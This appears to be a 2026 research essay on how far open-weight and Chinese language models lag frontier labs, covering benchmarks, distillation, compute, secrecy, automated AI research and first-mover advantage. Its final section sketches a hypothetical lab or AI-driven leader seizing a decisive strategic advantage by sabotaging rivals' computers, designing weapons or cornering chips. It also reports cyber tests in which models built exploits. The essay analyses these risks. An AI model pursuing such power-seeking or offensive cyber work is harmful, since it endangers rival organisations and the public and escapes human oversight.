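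*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), published by SemiAnalysis, a firm that researches the chip and AI industries, explains such swings by dividing the history of language models into three eras: early scaling, reasoning and agentic. Each era begins when a closed lab jumps ahead with a new method. Other labs then work out what it did, copy it and close the gap.

Cloutier and colleagues think each benchmark is useful only for comparing models from a particular era. People design a test to separate current models, developers improve their scores until it saturates, and interest fades. Grade-school word problems and single-function programming tasks could separate Llama 2 from GPT-3.5 in 2023, but they are useless for comparing Kimi K3 with Claude Fable 5. The researchers therefore measured each era with its own tests instead of drawing a single trend line through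 all of them.

They consider the summer of 2026 a real change for open models. They argue that hardly anyone used DeepSeek-R1 for economically valuable work, but that Z.ai's GLM 5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agentic tasks that lifted Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion.

### Held-out tests and long tasks

Developers can train their models for public benchmarks, deliberately or by accident, so open models' lag on private ones may be more informative. *How far behind are open models?* compared nine public and eight private benchmarks in spring 2026. It measured the lag as the time between a closed model first passing a certain score, such as 50 percent, and an open model doing the same. The lag was roughly 4 to 6 months on the public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on the private ones. On both, the lag was shortest around January 2025 and had grown since.

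The method produces fairly long lags because an open model that jumps from 40 to 60 percent passes several thresholds at once, including some that closed models passed long before, and each can count as an observation. This happens on both public and private benchmarks, so it does not explain why the private ones give longer lags. Testers often run Chinese models on third-party servers to keep their questions secret, and faulty hosting there might explain part of the difference. OpenAI also has access to most of the problems in FrontierMath, one of the private benchmarks, which may have raised its scores there.

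US government tests placed DeepSeek V4 Pro much further behind the frontier than the developer's own results did. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found in April that the model was about as capable as GPT-5 and about eight months behind the frontier. On the benchmarks DeepSeek picked for its technical report, the model was level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI had committed to its set of tests in advance.

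In CAISI's results, DeepSeek V4 Pro slightly beat Opus 4.6 on three public mathematics tests. But it scored 44 percent to Opus's 60 percent on PortBench, an unpublished test of translating programs into other programming languages, and 46 percent to 63 percent on a restricted set of abstract puzzles, ARC-AGI-2. Saturation can shrink a difference between two models but cannot reverse it, so either DeepSeek's model is relatively good at mathematics, or its training fitted the public tests better.

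The software tests don't settle which. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored within 3 percentage points of GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, on both the private PortBench and the public SWE-Bench Verified. The stronger models' scores are further apart on PortBench than on SWE-Bench Verified.

CAISI is also part of a government with a stake in the result. When its parent agency, NIST, announced an earlier evaluation of DeepSeek's models, the commerce secretary said it showed American dominance in AI. But British tests support a similar conclusion, at least on long tasks. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, measured GLM-5.2, a Z.ai model from June 2026, on two kinds of cybersecurity work. The model was four months behind on short tasks that each require a particular skill, and nearly seven months behind on simulated attacks that take many steps. AISI considers the second result weaker evidence because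 it has fewer such simulations.

The test "The Last Ones" is a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) jointly tested Kimi K3, which reached step 17, while the best American models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, and the strongest closed models did so in six or seven. On a separate test of 41 software flaws, K3 never managed to run code of its choice on the target, while the best models did so for about 20 of the flaws.

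A general index can miss weaknesses in specific areas. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, from November 2025, has an ECI of 145.6, above Claude Opus 4's 143.4. But CAISI found it weaker on agentic cybersecurity and software tasks than Opus 4, which is more than five months older.

GLM-5.2 has the widest range of published estimates of which closed model it matches. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) matched it to GPT-5.4 on the Artificial Analysis index. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) matched it to GPT-5.2 overall and to Opus 4.6 in cybersecurity. Z.ai placed its coding ability between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

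| Basis of comparison | Closed model at a similar level | Lag of GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai's own coding results | Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 | 2 months or less |
| Artificial Analysis index (yaroslavvb) | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| Short cyber tasks (AISI) | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Combined cyber tests (CAISI) | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Four domains combined (CAISI) | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| Long simulated attacks (AISI) | Opus 4.5 | nearly 7 months |

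AISI measured a shorter lag for GLM-5.2 than the 6 to 10 months it had found for open models through most of 2025. But it warned that open models might not repeat the jump in cyber skill that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April 2026. By October, the lag was somewhat longer. Using a version of the ECI built for cybersecurity, Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3, the best open model, was six to seven months behind closed models.

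Even so, GLM-5.3 can do some of what made Mythos Preview alarming. Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that it could build complete exploits without human help, five months after Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview could. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has a commercial reason to stress the danger of open models. But Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an independent test in which GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at a cost of about $1,000 per version.

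### Open versus closed, China versus the United States

The open-closed lag and the US-China lag are equal only when the best Chinese model is open and the best American one is closed. When scaling01 measured the US-China gap in July 2026, Kimi K3 was both the best Chinese model and the best open one. In March, however, the best Chinese model on the Arena was 39 points behind the best American one, and the best open model was about 48 points behind, so the best Chinese model was not open.

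American open models used to lead Chinese ones. *How far behind are open models?* repeated its analysis with only Chinese open models and found nearly the same lags from July 2024 onwards, but notably longer ones before that. By December 2026, according to Raschka, the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind closed models, while the best Chinese one, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. If Chinese labs had kept their weights private, the open-closed lag on this index would have been about six months instead of three, even though both countries could have built the same models.

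CAISI's trend lines put China about eight months behind in spring 2026, and scaling01's ECI figures put it four to six months behind in July. scaling01 suspects the true lag is longer, perhaps by about a month, because American labs test their models for safety more thoroughly before release.

scaling01 also made a forward-looking estimate. If both countries' trends continued, Chinese models would reach the level of Mythos Preview in March 2027, eleven months after its launch, or in late December 2026 at the earliest. On the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, this happened sooner. In November 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored higher than Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos Preview. That was seven months after the launch of Mythos Preview. The forecast was for the ECI, on which Chinese models have trailed further, so it may still turn out right on its own scale.

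### Is the lag shrinking to zero?

In June 2026, a chart circulated on Twitter showing the lag of open models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index shrinking steadily from mid-2024. In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, Dborin (2026) extended the line of best fit and found that the lag reached zero on 3 December 2026. When he repeated the exercise for 18 measures from Artificial Analysis, the average lag was almost flat, at just under five months throughout.

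The coding index accounted for much of the apparent catch-up. Its lag fell from 15 months to one or two, while the lag on most other measures grew moderately. The 18 measures include the overall index and several of its parts, so they are weaker evidence than 18 independent tests. But they show that the overall index had moved with a minority of its components. scaling01 calculates that agentic and short coding tasks made up 58 percent of that index's weight.

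The collapse disappears on the ECI. *how far do open weights trail the frontier* redrew the chart with ECI scores and got a clearly different curve. scaling01's trend lines also differ by index, with Chinese models overtaking American ones in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index but never on the ECI.

The time horizons measured by METR gave another reason to expect convergence, but a later estimate casts doubt on it. In September 2026, Mozilla, which promotes open-source software, estimated in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) that open models were 4.4 months behind. It also estimated that their time horizons doubled every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. On these figures, closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long, and open models would catch up in about eleven months. But two months later, METR estimated that time horizons at the frontier were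 doubling every 3.6 months. If that is right and open models still double every 3.9 months, they are slowly falling further behind.

Cloutier and colleagues found that open models took half as long in each era as in the previous one to match the era's first closed model. This is better evidence that copying has become faster, though it is based on three eras and on the firm's own choice of models and tests. It does not imply that the lag is heading for zero, because closed labs keep improving their models after the first release of an era. An open model can quickly match the first reasoning or agentic model and still be months behind the latest one.

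### The latest figures

Raschka published his figures on 3 December 2026, the date on which Dborin's line reached zero. Claude Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis Progress Index with 368. The best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier.

Three months is probably close to the lower limit for the lag. Raschka matches each open model to the next closed model above it, which gives the shortest lag, and he counts only models that the public can use. According to scaling01, Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, three and a half months before the company released Fable 5. If Mythos Preview was at least as capable as Fable 5, counting from February would lengthen Ergo's lag from six months to more than nine.

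The gap in points may be growing even if the lag in time is not. According to Mozilla, the best open model was 5 ECI points behind on 1 September 2026. The best closed models then improved quickly. In October, Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon tied at 166, behind two other models (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). By 11 November, Fable 5.2 had reached 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), 14 points above the 160 that scaling01 gives for Fable 5, released in June. At this pace, a three-month lag is a gap of slightly more than 8 points.

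A reasonable estimate for late 2026 is that open-weight models trail the frontier by three to four months on broad public benchmarks. The latest figure for cybersecurity is six to seven months, and Epoch AI found a lag of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. The estimates of eight months or more on private tests date from the spring, before GLM-5.3 and both Kimi K3 models were released, so that lag may have shrunk since.

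## What keeps the labs close, and what could pull them apart?

Labs stay close in capability because methods, people, chips and even the answers of finished models move between companies. A gap can open when the leader has something its rivals cannot get, such as far more computing power or an AI system that speeds up its research. Up to November 2026, the two leading labs remained close. *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the best public models of Anthropic and OpenAI were level on the ECI at about 174.

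### Published methods, visible results and staff

A new lab can learn much of what it needs from published work. Google researchers described the transformer, the network design behind GPT, Claude and Gemini, in an open paper in 2017. The closed labs have since become more secretive, but developers of open-weight models still publish many of their methods. When OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024, it did not explain in detail how it had trained them. Four months later, DeepSeek released R1 with a paper describing a training method that any lab could follow.

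Open weights save rivals even more work. Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent American developers now build products on Chinese open models. A company without a frontier model of its own can therefore start a few months behind the frontier instead of years behind.

Published results help rivals even when the method stays secret. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a chart of the company's internal perplexity scores, which measure how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. The chart shows the logarithm of perplexity, where lower is better. By Parekh's reading, the value was about 0.91 for GPT-4, changed little from late 2023 to 2025, and then fell steeply to 0.76 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.73 for an unreleased model.

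Each lab measures perplexity on its own text, so Anthropic and Google cannot compare their scores with these. But they now know that large gains in basic prediction were still possible in 2026, and they can assign people and chips to finding them. Reasoning models spread in a similar way after OpenAI showed that they worked.

Staff who change employers bring what they know, including the results of failed experiments, which papers usually leave out. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and Dario Amodei had worked at Baidu and Google before he joined OpenAI. The VC Corner, a newsletter for investors, reported in *Anthropic Just Hired a Nobel Laureate, an OpenAI Co-Founder* that Anthropic hired one of OpenAI's co-founders in 2026. These are anecdotes, and it is hard to say how many months of lag such a hire removes.

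### Common chip suppliers

The labs rent data centres and buy chips from a few companies, so a better chip usually reaches several labs at about the same time. According to an Anthropic announcement published by GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, recent agreements will give the company up to five gigawatts of capacity from Amazon, five gigawatts of Google's own AI chips from Google and Broadcom, and access to SpaceX's Colossus data centres. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

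Google and SpaceX, which owns xAI, have both sold Anthropic computing capacity that they could have used for their own models, which compete with Claude. Google's skill in designing chips therefore gives its own lab less of an advantage than it otherwise would. Even with common suppliers, the number of chips each lab gets still depends on its money and, for Chinese labs, on American export rules.

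### Distillation

Chinese developers also train models on answers from stronger American ones. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report, draws on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, and corporate and government documents. In a 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translated them with another OpenAI model. They then trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further on the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages.

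A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation appeals to labs short of chips because they can reuse the result of one expensive query. Once an American model has solved a hard problem, a Chinese team can train on the solution as often as it likes. The Shanghai researchers also warned that relying too heavily on distillation could stifle original research and leave developers dependent on other companies' breakthroughs.

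Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' answers to build competing models. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web. In July, US Commerce Department officials had warned Chinese regulators in Chengdu that some of this activity could amount to intellectual property theft. The Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against actual theft, but made no concrete commitments.

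People disagree about how much distillation explains China's catch-up. A US official told Reuters that Washington believes distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Neither side is neutral, because American officials would rather blame copying than admit that export controls have failed, and Chinese developers want credit for their own work.

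A delay at Z.ai offers some evidence that distillation had been saving the company time. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November 2026. According to an anonymous source, it missed that date partly because American labs had become better at preventing distillation.

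Distillation probably saves Chinese labs some months, but the evidence doesn't establish that it is the main reason they have caught up. On 23 November, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters. If that is true, Z.ai can also make large gains through engineering.

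Imitation also does little to explain why OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are close in capability. These labs keep overtaking each other, and a lab that only imitates a stronger model's answers is unlikely to overtake that model.

### Unequal computing power and revenue

The leading labs do not publish how much computing power they use, so outsiders compare how much the labs have promised to buy. Parekh puts Anthropic's commitments at about $895 billion and OpenAI's at about $750 billion. About a year earlier, Fortune reported that OpenAI alone had signed infrastructure deals worth more than $1 trillion, and that Anthropic was spending much less than some rivals. Parekh's lower 2026 figure for OpenAI suggests that the two sources count different things. The commitments also cover years to come, so they are a poor measure of how many chips each lab has now.

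If each lab's computing power grows fourfold a year and capability depends on nothing else, a lab with R times as much computing power as its rival is ln(R) / ln(4) years ahead. This lead stays the same as long as R does. If R is 1.19, the ratio of Anthropic's commitments to OpenAI's, the lead is about a month and a half. It is six months if R is 2 and twenty months if R is 10.

Revenue could make R grow, because a lab that sells more can buy more chips, train a better model and sell still more. Sacra's *Anthropic* estimates that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $80 billion at the end of October 2026. Parekh puts Anthropic's at $81 billion and says OpenAI's is heading for about $70 billion. On these figures, each lab has committed to spend roughly eleven times its annual revenue on computing.

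Anthropic's lead in revenue may be smaller than it looks. According to The VC Corner, Anthropic counts some of what customers pay through cloud resellers as its own revenue, which inflates its figure relative to companies that report only their share. Its quarterly growth also slowed, according to Sacra, from 144 percent in the second quarter of 2026, when revenue was $11.6 billion, to 47 percent in the third, when revenue was $17.0 billion.

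A lab with less revenue can also raise money from investors. Parekh reports that OpenAI's last private funding round valued it at $1.25 trillion, while Anthropic's shares were worth about $1.2 trillion in late November. With valuations this close, either lab can probably pay for its next model even if the other sells more.

Chinese labs face a harder limit. Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has required a licence before Chinese companies can access large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips in overseas data centres. According to The Business Times, Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases and expects the gap to grow to twelve months or more if it loses this access entirely.

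The longer interval between releases would increase Moonshot's average lag even if its models were as close to the frontier at release as before. If each model is three months behind the frontier at release and the next follows six months later, the lag grows from three months to nine between releases and averages six. With twelve months between releases, the lag grows to fifteen months and averages nine.

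### Secrecy

A lab can slow copying by keeping its methods secret. In autumn 2026, METR spent eleven weeks studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

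Anthropic was about to list its shares and may have had other reasons for discretion, but the redactions suggest it believes it has found things its rivals have not. It did let METR publish the main result, that AI was substantially speeding up Anthropic's research, so those rivals know what to aim for.

Keeping a model private also prevents distillation, because outsiders cannot collect its answers. But the lab then gives up sales revenue that it needs to buy chips, so it may fall behind in computing power unless investors replace that revenue.

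### What is a four-month lag worth?

If two labs improve along the same curve and one started four months earlier, the other stays four months behind however fast capability grows, but the capability gap between their models widens as growth speeds up.

If METR's time horizon doubles every T months, a lab that is L months ahead can handle tasks 2^(L/T) times as long. METR's old estimate of T was seven months, according to *METR Time Horizons*, so horizons grew a little more than threefold a year. At METR's November 2026 estimate of 3.6 months, they grow about tenfold a year. The table shows how many times longer the leader's tasks are at both rates, and at a still faster one for comparison.

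| Doubling time | Two-month lag | Four-month lag | Seven-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.2 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 3.6 months | 1.5 | 2.2 | 3.8 |
| 1.8 months (hypothetical) | 2.2 | 4.7 | 14.8 |

The best public models now have a time horizon of up to 27 hours on METR's newer tasks. A model four months behind would have a horizon of about 12.5 hours at the current rate of growth, or about 18 hours if horizons still doubled every seven months. Customers might need the leader's model for a 20-hour task in either case, but at the current rate they might also need it for many shorter tasks, such as those that take 15 hours.

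The doubling time is more certain than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to complete each task. The doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent, so a four-month lag still means a 2.0- to 2.4-fold difference in time horizon. A systematic error in the human times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3, but if it affected both labs' models equally, the ratio between their horizons would stay the same.

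The same ratio between two time horizons doesn't always represent the same difference in ability. Fithian (2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are only slightly harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Outside the 2-to-30-minute range, difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of task length. Today's horizons are far above that range, so a factor of 2.2 probably reflects a real difference in ability.

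METR's chart may still overstate the difference between labs in everyday work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of the chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. The extrapolated time horizon, measured as the length of tasks that AI completes 80 percent of the time, was 33 times the horizon in OpenAI's data and 41 times that in Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. If horizons double more slowly in real work than on METR's tests, a four-month lag between labs makes less difference in that work.

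### When does the lag itself change?

The lag grows if the leader gains resources or tools that the follower lacks, and copying shrinks it. Suppose the leader is ahead by G, measured in months of ordinary progress. Each month, its extra resources add a to this lead, and copying removes a fraction c of it. The lead stops changing when a = cG, so it settles at

G = a / c.

For example, a leader that works 20 percent faster than its rival adds 0.2 months of progress to its lead every month. If copying removes a tenth of the lead each month, the lead settles at two months. If the leader alone then gets a tool that makes it twice as fast as its rival, it adds one month to its lead every month. The lead then grows towards ten months, reaching almost eight within a year.

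These numbers are only illustrative, but they show why it matters whether labs are close because they copy each other quickly or because they happen to be level for now. When c is large, even a much faster leader gets only a modest lead. When c is close to zero, any lasting advantage in speed produces a lead that keeps growing, and two labs can look level just before one pulls away. Secrecy lowers c, while published methods, staff moves and distillation raise it.

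### Does automated AI research widen leads?

An AI system that does AI research is the tool most likely to make one lab much faster. METR's study of Anthropic is the best evidence so far that such systems matter. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the change, and tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current speed-up to AI.

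A lab can double its rate of progress without extending its lead in time over other labs. Suppose every lab doubles its rate once its models reach a certain level, and the follower reaches that level four months after the leader. The gap in capability then doubles, but the follower is still four months behind. Automated research extends the leader's lead in time only if the follower can't make equal use of it at the same level.

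Whether a follower could do so depends partly on how much research AI can do without more chips. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the feedback loop into three steps: better models supply more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces better models. He now thinks the first step is much stronger than he did before, because a moderate rise in ECI recently brought a large increase in research labour.

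The second step matters most for competition between labs. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, so extra labour may achieve little without extra chips. In that case, leads would depend mainly on computing power, and two labs with equal numbers of chips would stay close even if one had a better model doing its research. But if AI models can replace experiments, or choose better ones, the lab with the best model would pull ahead of a rival with the same number of chips.

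Davidson argues that the doubling at Anthropic rules out the strongest version of the bottleneck view, since labour grew faster and computing power did not. He still thinks chips could become a bottleneck later. Some algorithms may also work only in very large training runs, and even excellent AI researchers could not find those without more computing power. Mowshowitz (2026) is less cautious in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. He stresses that METR observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, and thinks recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems build better AI systems, could be less than a year away.

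The leader would also have a head start in using each new model, especially if it keeps its best model for its own researchers instead of selling it.

The basic technique for automating AI research is already public. *The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) describes autoresearch, a program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in which an AI agent edits training code, runs five-minute experiments and keeps the changes that improve the result, all on a single chip. A frontier lab's advantage therefore lies in its models, its chips and its unpublished methods.

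Automation at the leading labs is also far from complete. Benaich reports that, by Anthropic's own index, Claude led 26 percent of the company's measured model research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. People still set the tasks and supervised the work. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI found that the acceleration in AI progress was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers. Choices about which experiments to run are much harder to check, so labs may not be able to automate them as quickly.

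The scores so far do not show automated research widening the gap between the top two labs. From August 2025 to November 2026, Anthropic's best ECI score rose by about 29 points, from 144.7 to 174, and OpenAI's rose by 24, from 150. Both labs sped up, gaining more than the 14 points a year that Epoch AI had estimated for the frontier. Anthropic started about 5 points behind, and its larger gain brought it level with OpenAI.

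This may also explain why METR's estimate of the speed-up falls from about 2 to 1.4 when it includes models from other labs. If Anthropic was partly catching up with advances other labs had already made, its own progress would have accelerated more than the frontier did. Some of the apparent effect of automated research would then come from convergence.

Automated research is still the most plausible way for one lab to pull far ahead, because it could suddenly speed up the leader's research and outsiders might not notice. If two labs both double their speed, the gap between them stays the same, but if the leader becomes ten times as fast while a chip shortage limits its rival to twice the old speed, the lead will grow by eight months of ordinary progress every month.

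### Anthropic's forecast of 2023

Anthropic once predicted that the companies that trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up in later cycles. The prediction appeared in a pitch deck for investors, which TechCrunch reported on in April 2023. In the deck, Anthropic said that it planned to spend about $1 billion over eighteen months on a model ten times as capable as the best of the day, and that such models could begin to automate large parts of the economy.

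The forecast concerns what happens after 2026, so it is too early to call it wrong. It also has some support. Benaich described the frontier in October 2026 as a race between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the same three labs that were at the top in 2024. xAI is the only newcomer to have taken the lead on the ECI. It held the lead for a month, and its parent company now rents computing power to Anthropic.

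But the forecast assumed that the best models would give their makers a large and lasting advantage, and there is little sign of that yet. OpenAI led the ECI in August 2025 but had lost first place to Anthropic by June 2026, and Chinese labs have stayed within months of both.

Most companies can no longer afford to train a frontier model. Anthropic's computing commitments are now nearly 900 times the $1 billion it planned to spend on its next model in 2023. A newcomer can download a model a few months behind the frontier but would need enormous sums to train a better one.

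## Is it still an advantage to be first?

Being first is still an advantage, but mainly because of the products and customers a lab gains, since rivals soon match its model. Technical leads have turned out to be short, although Anthropic's 2023 investor pitch assumed a large first-mover advantage. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was 70 percent higher than OpenAI's, even though their best models scored about the same.

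*First Movers Advantages* (Lieberman and Montgomery, 1988) reviewed the economic research on pioneers and found that they can lead in technology, buy up scarce assets before rivals do, or win customers who would find it costly to switch. According to the UCLA Anderson Review, the paper also noted that pioneers bear far higher start-up costs than followers and that newer technology can make their investments obsolete.

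### A technical lead

In a fast-moving industry, patents, secrecy and experience don't protect a pioneer's technical lead for long. Each new generation of technology gives rivals another chance to overtake the leader.

Anthropic's biggest success is Claude Code, a coding agent in which a model reads a company's code, edits files and runs tests. Anthropic launched it in February 2025, and OpenAI followed with a command-line agent in April and a cloud version in May, according to Sacra. Most of Anthropic's revenue growth came after these launches. Its annualised revenue was $4 billion in July 2025, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO, potentially beating OpenAI to Wall Street*, compared with about $80 billion in October 2026.

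A head start of two or three months can hardly explain growth that came so long afterwards. Anthropic was also not the first company with a coding agent, since Cognition had shown Devin in March 2024. Cloutier and colleagues think Anthropic was the first to get the whole product right, and that OpenAI's agent was crude by comparison while the company pursued side projects such as web browsers. If they are right, Anthropic won by having the better product for many months.

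OpenAI and Anthropic also have less time to benefit from a lead over each other. Cloutier and colleagues calculate that the two labs have released a model every 51 days on average since coding agents took off, compared with every 120 days in the reasoning era and every 213 days before that. A customer who always wants the best model now has a reason to compare the labs' models about seven times a year.

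### Chips, data centres and capital

Labs that reserve computing power early pay less for it. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term capacity. According to the company's prospectus, quoted in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), this capacity "currently costs significantly more" than comparable capacity under multi-year contracts. If the short-term price was 50 percent higher, earlier contracts would have saved Anthropic about $1.7 billion, or 10 percent of the quarter's revenue.

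Half of Anthropic's roughly $895 billion of commitments falls due before 2031 and nearly all the rest by 2045, according to Sacra. These contracts protect the company from a shortage, but if chips become much cheaper or demand disappoints, it will still have to pay, while a follower can buy better chips later. Early contracts also do not shut out rivals, because the same suppliers sell to several labs and OpenAI has large commitments of its own.

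Anthropic was also the first of the two to go public. On 17 November, its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) offered 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. Two days later, the offering had grown to 980 million shares at $83, worth about $81 billion, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Pejic's *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race* (2026) puts the total at $107 billion, including a private placement.

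Pejic considers access to capital a major barrier to rivals. He argues that public investors would probably value OpenAI below the $1.25 trillion valuation of its private funding round, which makes it harder to list its shares. OpenAI can still raise money privately. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reports that OpenAI had completed the first $11 billion of a round at that valuation and put off its listing until 2027.

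Pejic also claims that cash often translates "linearly" into model quality. That is hard to reconcile with the two labs' tie on the ECI in November, although Anthropic has hardly had time to spend the money from its share sale.

### How easily customers switch

Companies often use both OpenAI and Anthropic and move work between them as new releases change which model is best, according to Sacra. Contracts do little to stop them. Usage-based fees made up 79 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. At the end of September, its customers had committed to $13.8 billion of future purchases, less than Anthropic earns in one quarter.

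Existing customers have nevertheless stayed and spent more. Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900 percent, meaning that a group of customers was paying about nine times what the same group had paid a year earlier. This mostly reflects increased use of AI, and doesn't prove that customers would find it hard to leave. Spellbook, which sells contract-review software, moved much of its spending on models to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product.

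DoorDash, a delivery company, told US lawmakers that it could switch away from most of the Chinese models it uses, but would need about six months to replace one that is embedded in a larger system, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026).

If switching models takes six months and rivals match every advance within four, a customer who leaves for a better model would finish the move two months after the old supplier had caught up. Moderate switching costs can therefore protect a supplier from a rival's brief lead. But they protect whichever supplier's model the customer has already integrated, whether or not that supplier was first to the capability.

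### Extra profit while a lead lasts

One advantage of being first is the extra profit a lab earns until rivals catch up. A lead that earns an extra $1 billion a month is worth $12 billion if rivals need a year to match it and $4 billion if they need four months. For scale, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports an adjusted operating margin of 15 percent, which leaves out share-based pay and some charitable charges. On quarterly revenue of $17 billion, that is an adjusted operating profit of about $0.85 billion a month.

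If being first costs more than following, the net gain from being first shrinks faster than the lag. Suppose a lead is worth $1 billion a month, and getting there first costs $3 billion more than following because the follower can skip the failed experiments. When the lag drops from a year to four months, the net gain falls from $9 billion to $1 billion.

Market growth can make up for a shorter lead. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was twelve times its level a year before. If the extra profit only tripled, to $3 billion a month, a four-month lead would again bring in $12 billion. Fast copying reduces the value of a lead, but in a market growing this quickly, a short lead may still be worth more than a longer one was a few years ago.

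A lead is also worth more when customers are slow to switch. If half the extra profit continued for six months after the lead ended, the four-month lead in the original example would bring in $7 billion instead of $4 billion.

### A gain that rivals cannot undo

Another kind of advantage would last even after rivals caught up. The extreme case is a lead big enough for the leader to take over the world. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the term for this, "decisive strategic advantage", in his book *Superintelligence* (2014).

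The value of such a prize depends on whether the lead lasts long enough to become permanent, so it doesn't grow with each extra month. If the leader needs two months to make its position permanent, a four-month lead is as good as a twelve-month one, but if it needs six months, only the twelve-month lead is long enough.

The argument that a lead of a few months could be enough depends on AI systems taking over AI research. If they made the leader's research ten times as fast, and its rival got equally good systems four months later, the leader would by then be ahead by as much research as used to take 40 months.

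During those four months, the leader might sabotage its rivals' computers, design weapons that nobody could counter, or earn enough to buy up most of the world's advanced chips. If the leader succeeded at any of these, its rivals' new systems would arrive too late.

Anthropic thinks research may soon become much faster. In its prospectus, as quoted by Rijo, it warned that it may "imminently" meet its definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". In June, Fortune (2026) reported that people at Anthropic had written that AI systems could not yet build their own successors, but might be able to sooner than most institutions were ready for.

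In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that such self-improvement is Anthropic's core business plan, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. A prospectus has to warn investors about what could go wrong, so the expectation of losing may be partly legal caution. But if Mowshowitz is right about the plan, Anthropic expects more from automated research than a few months of higher prices.

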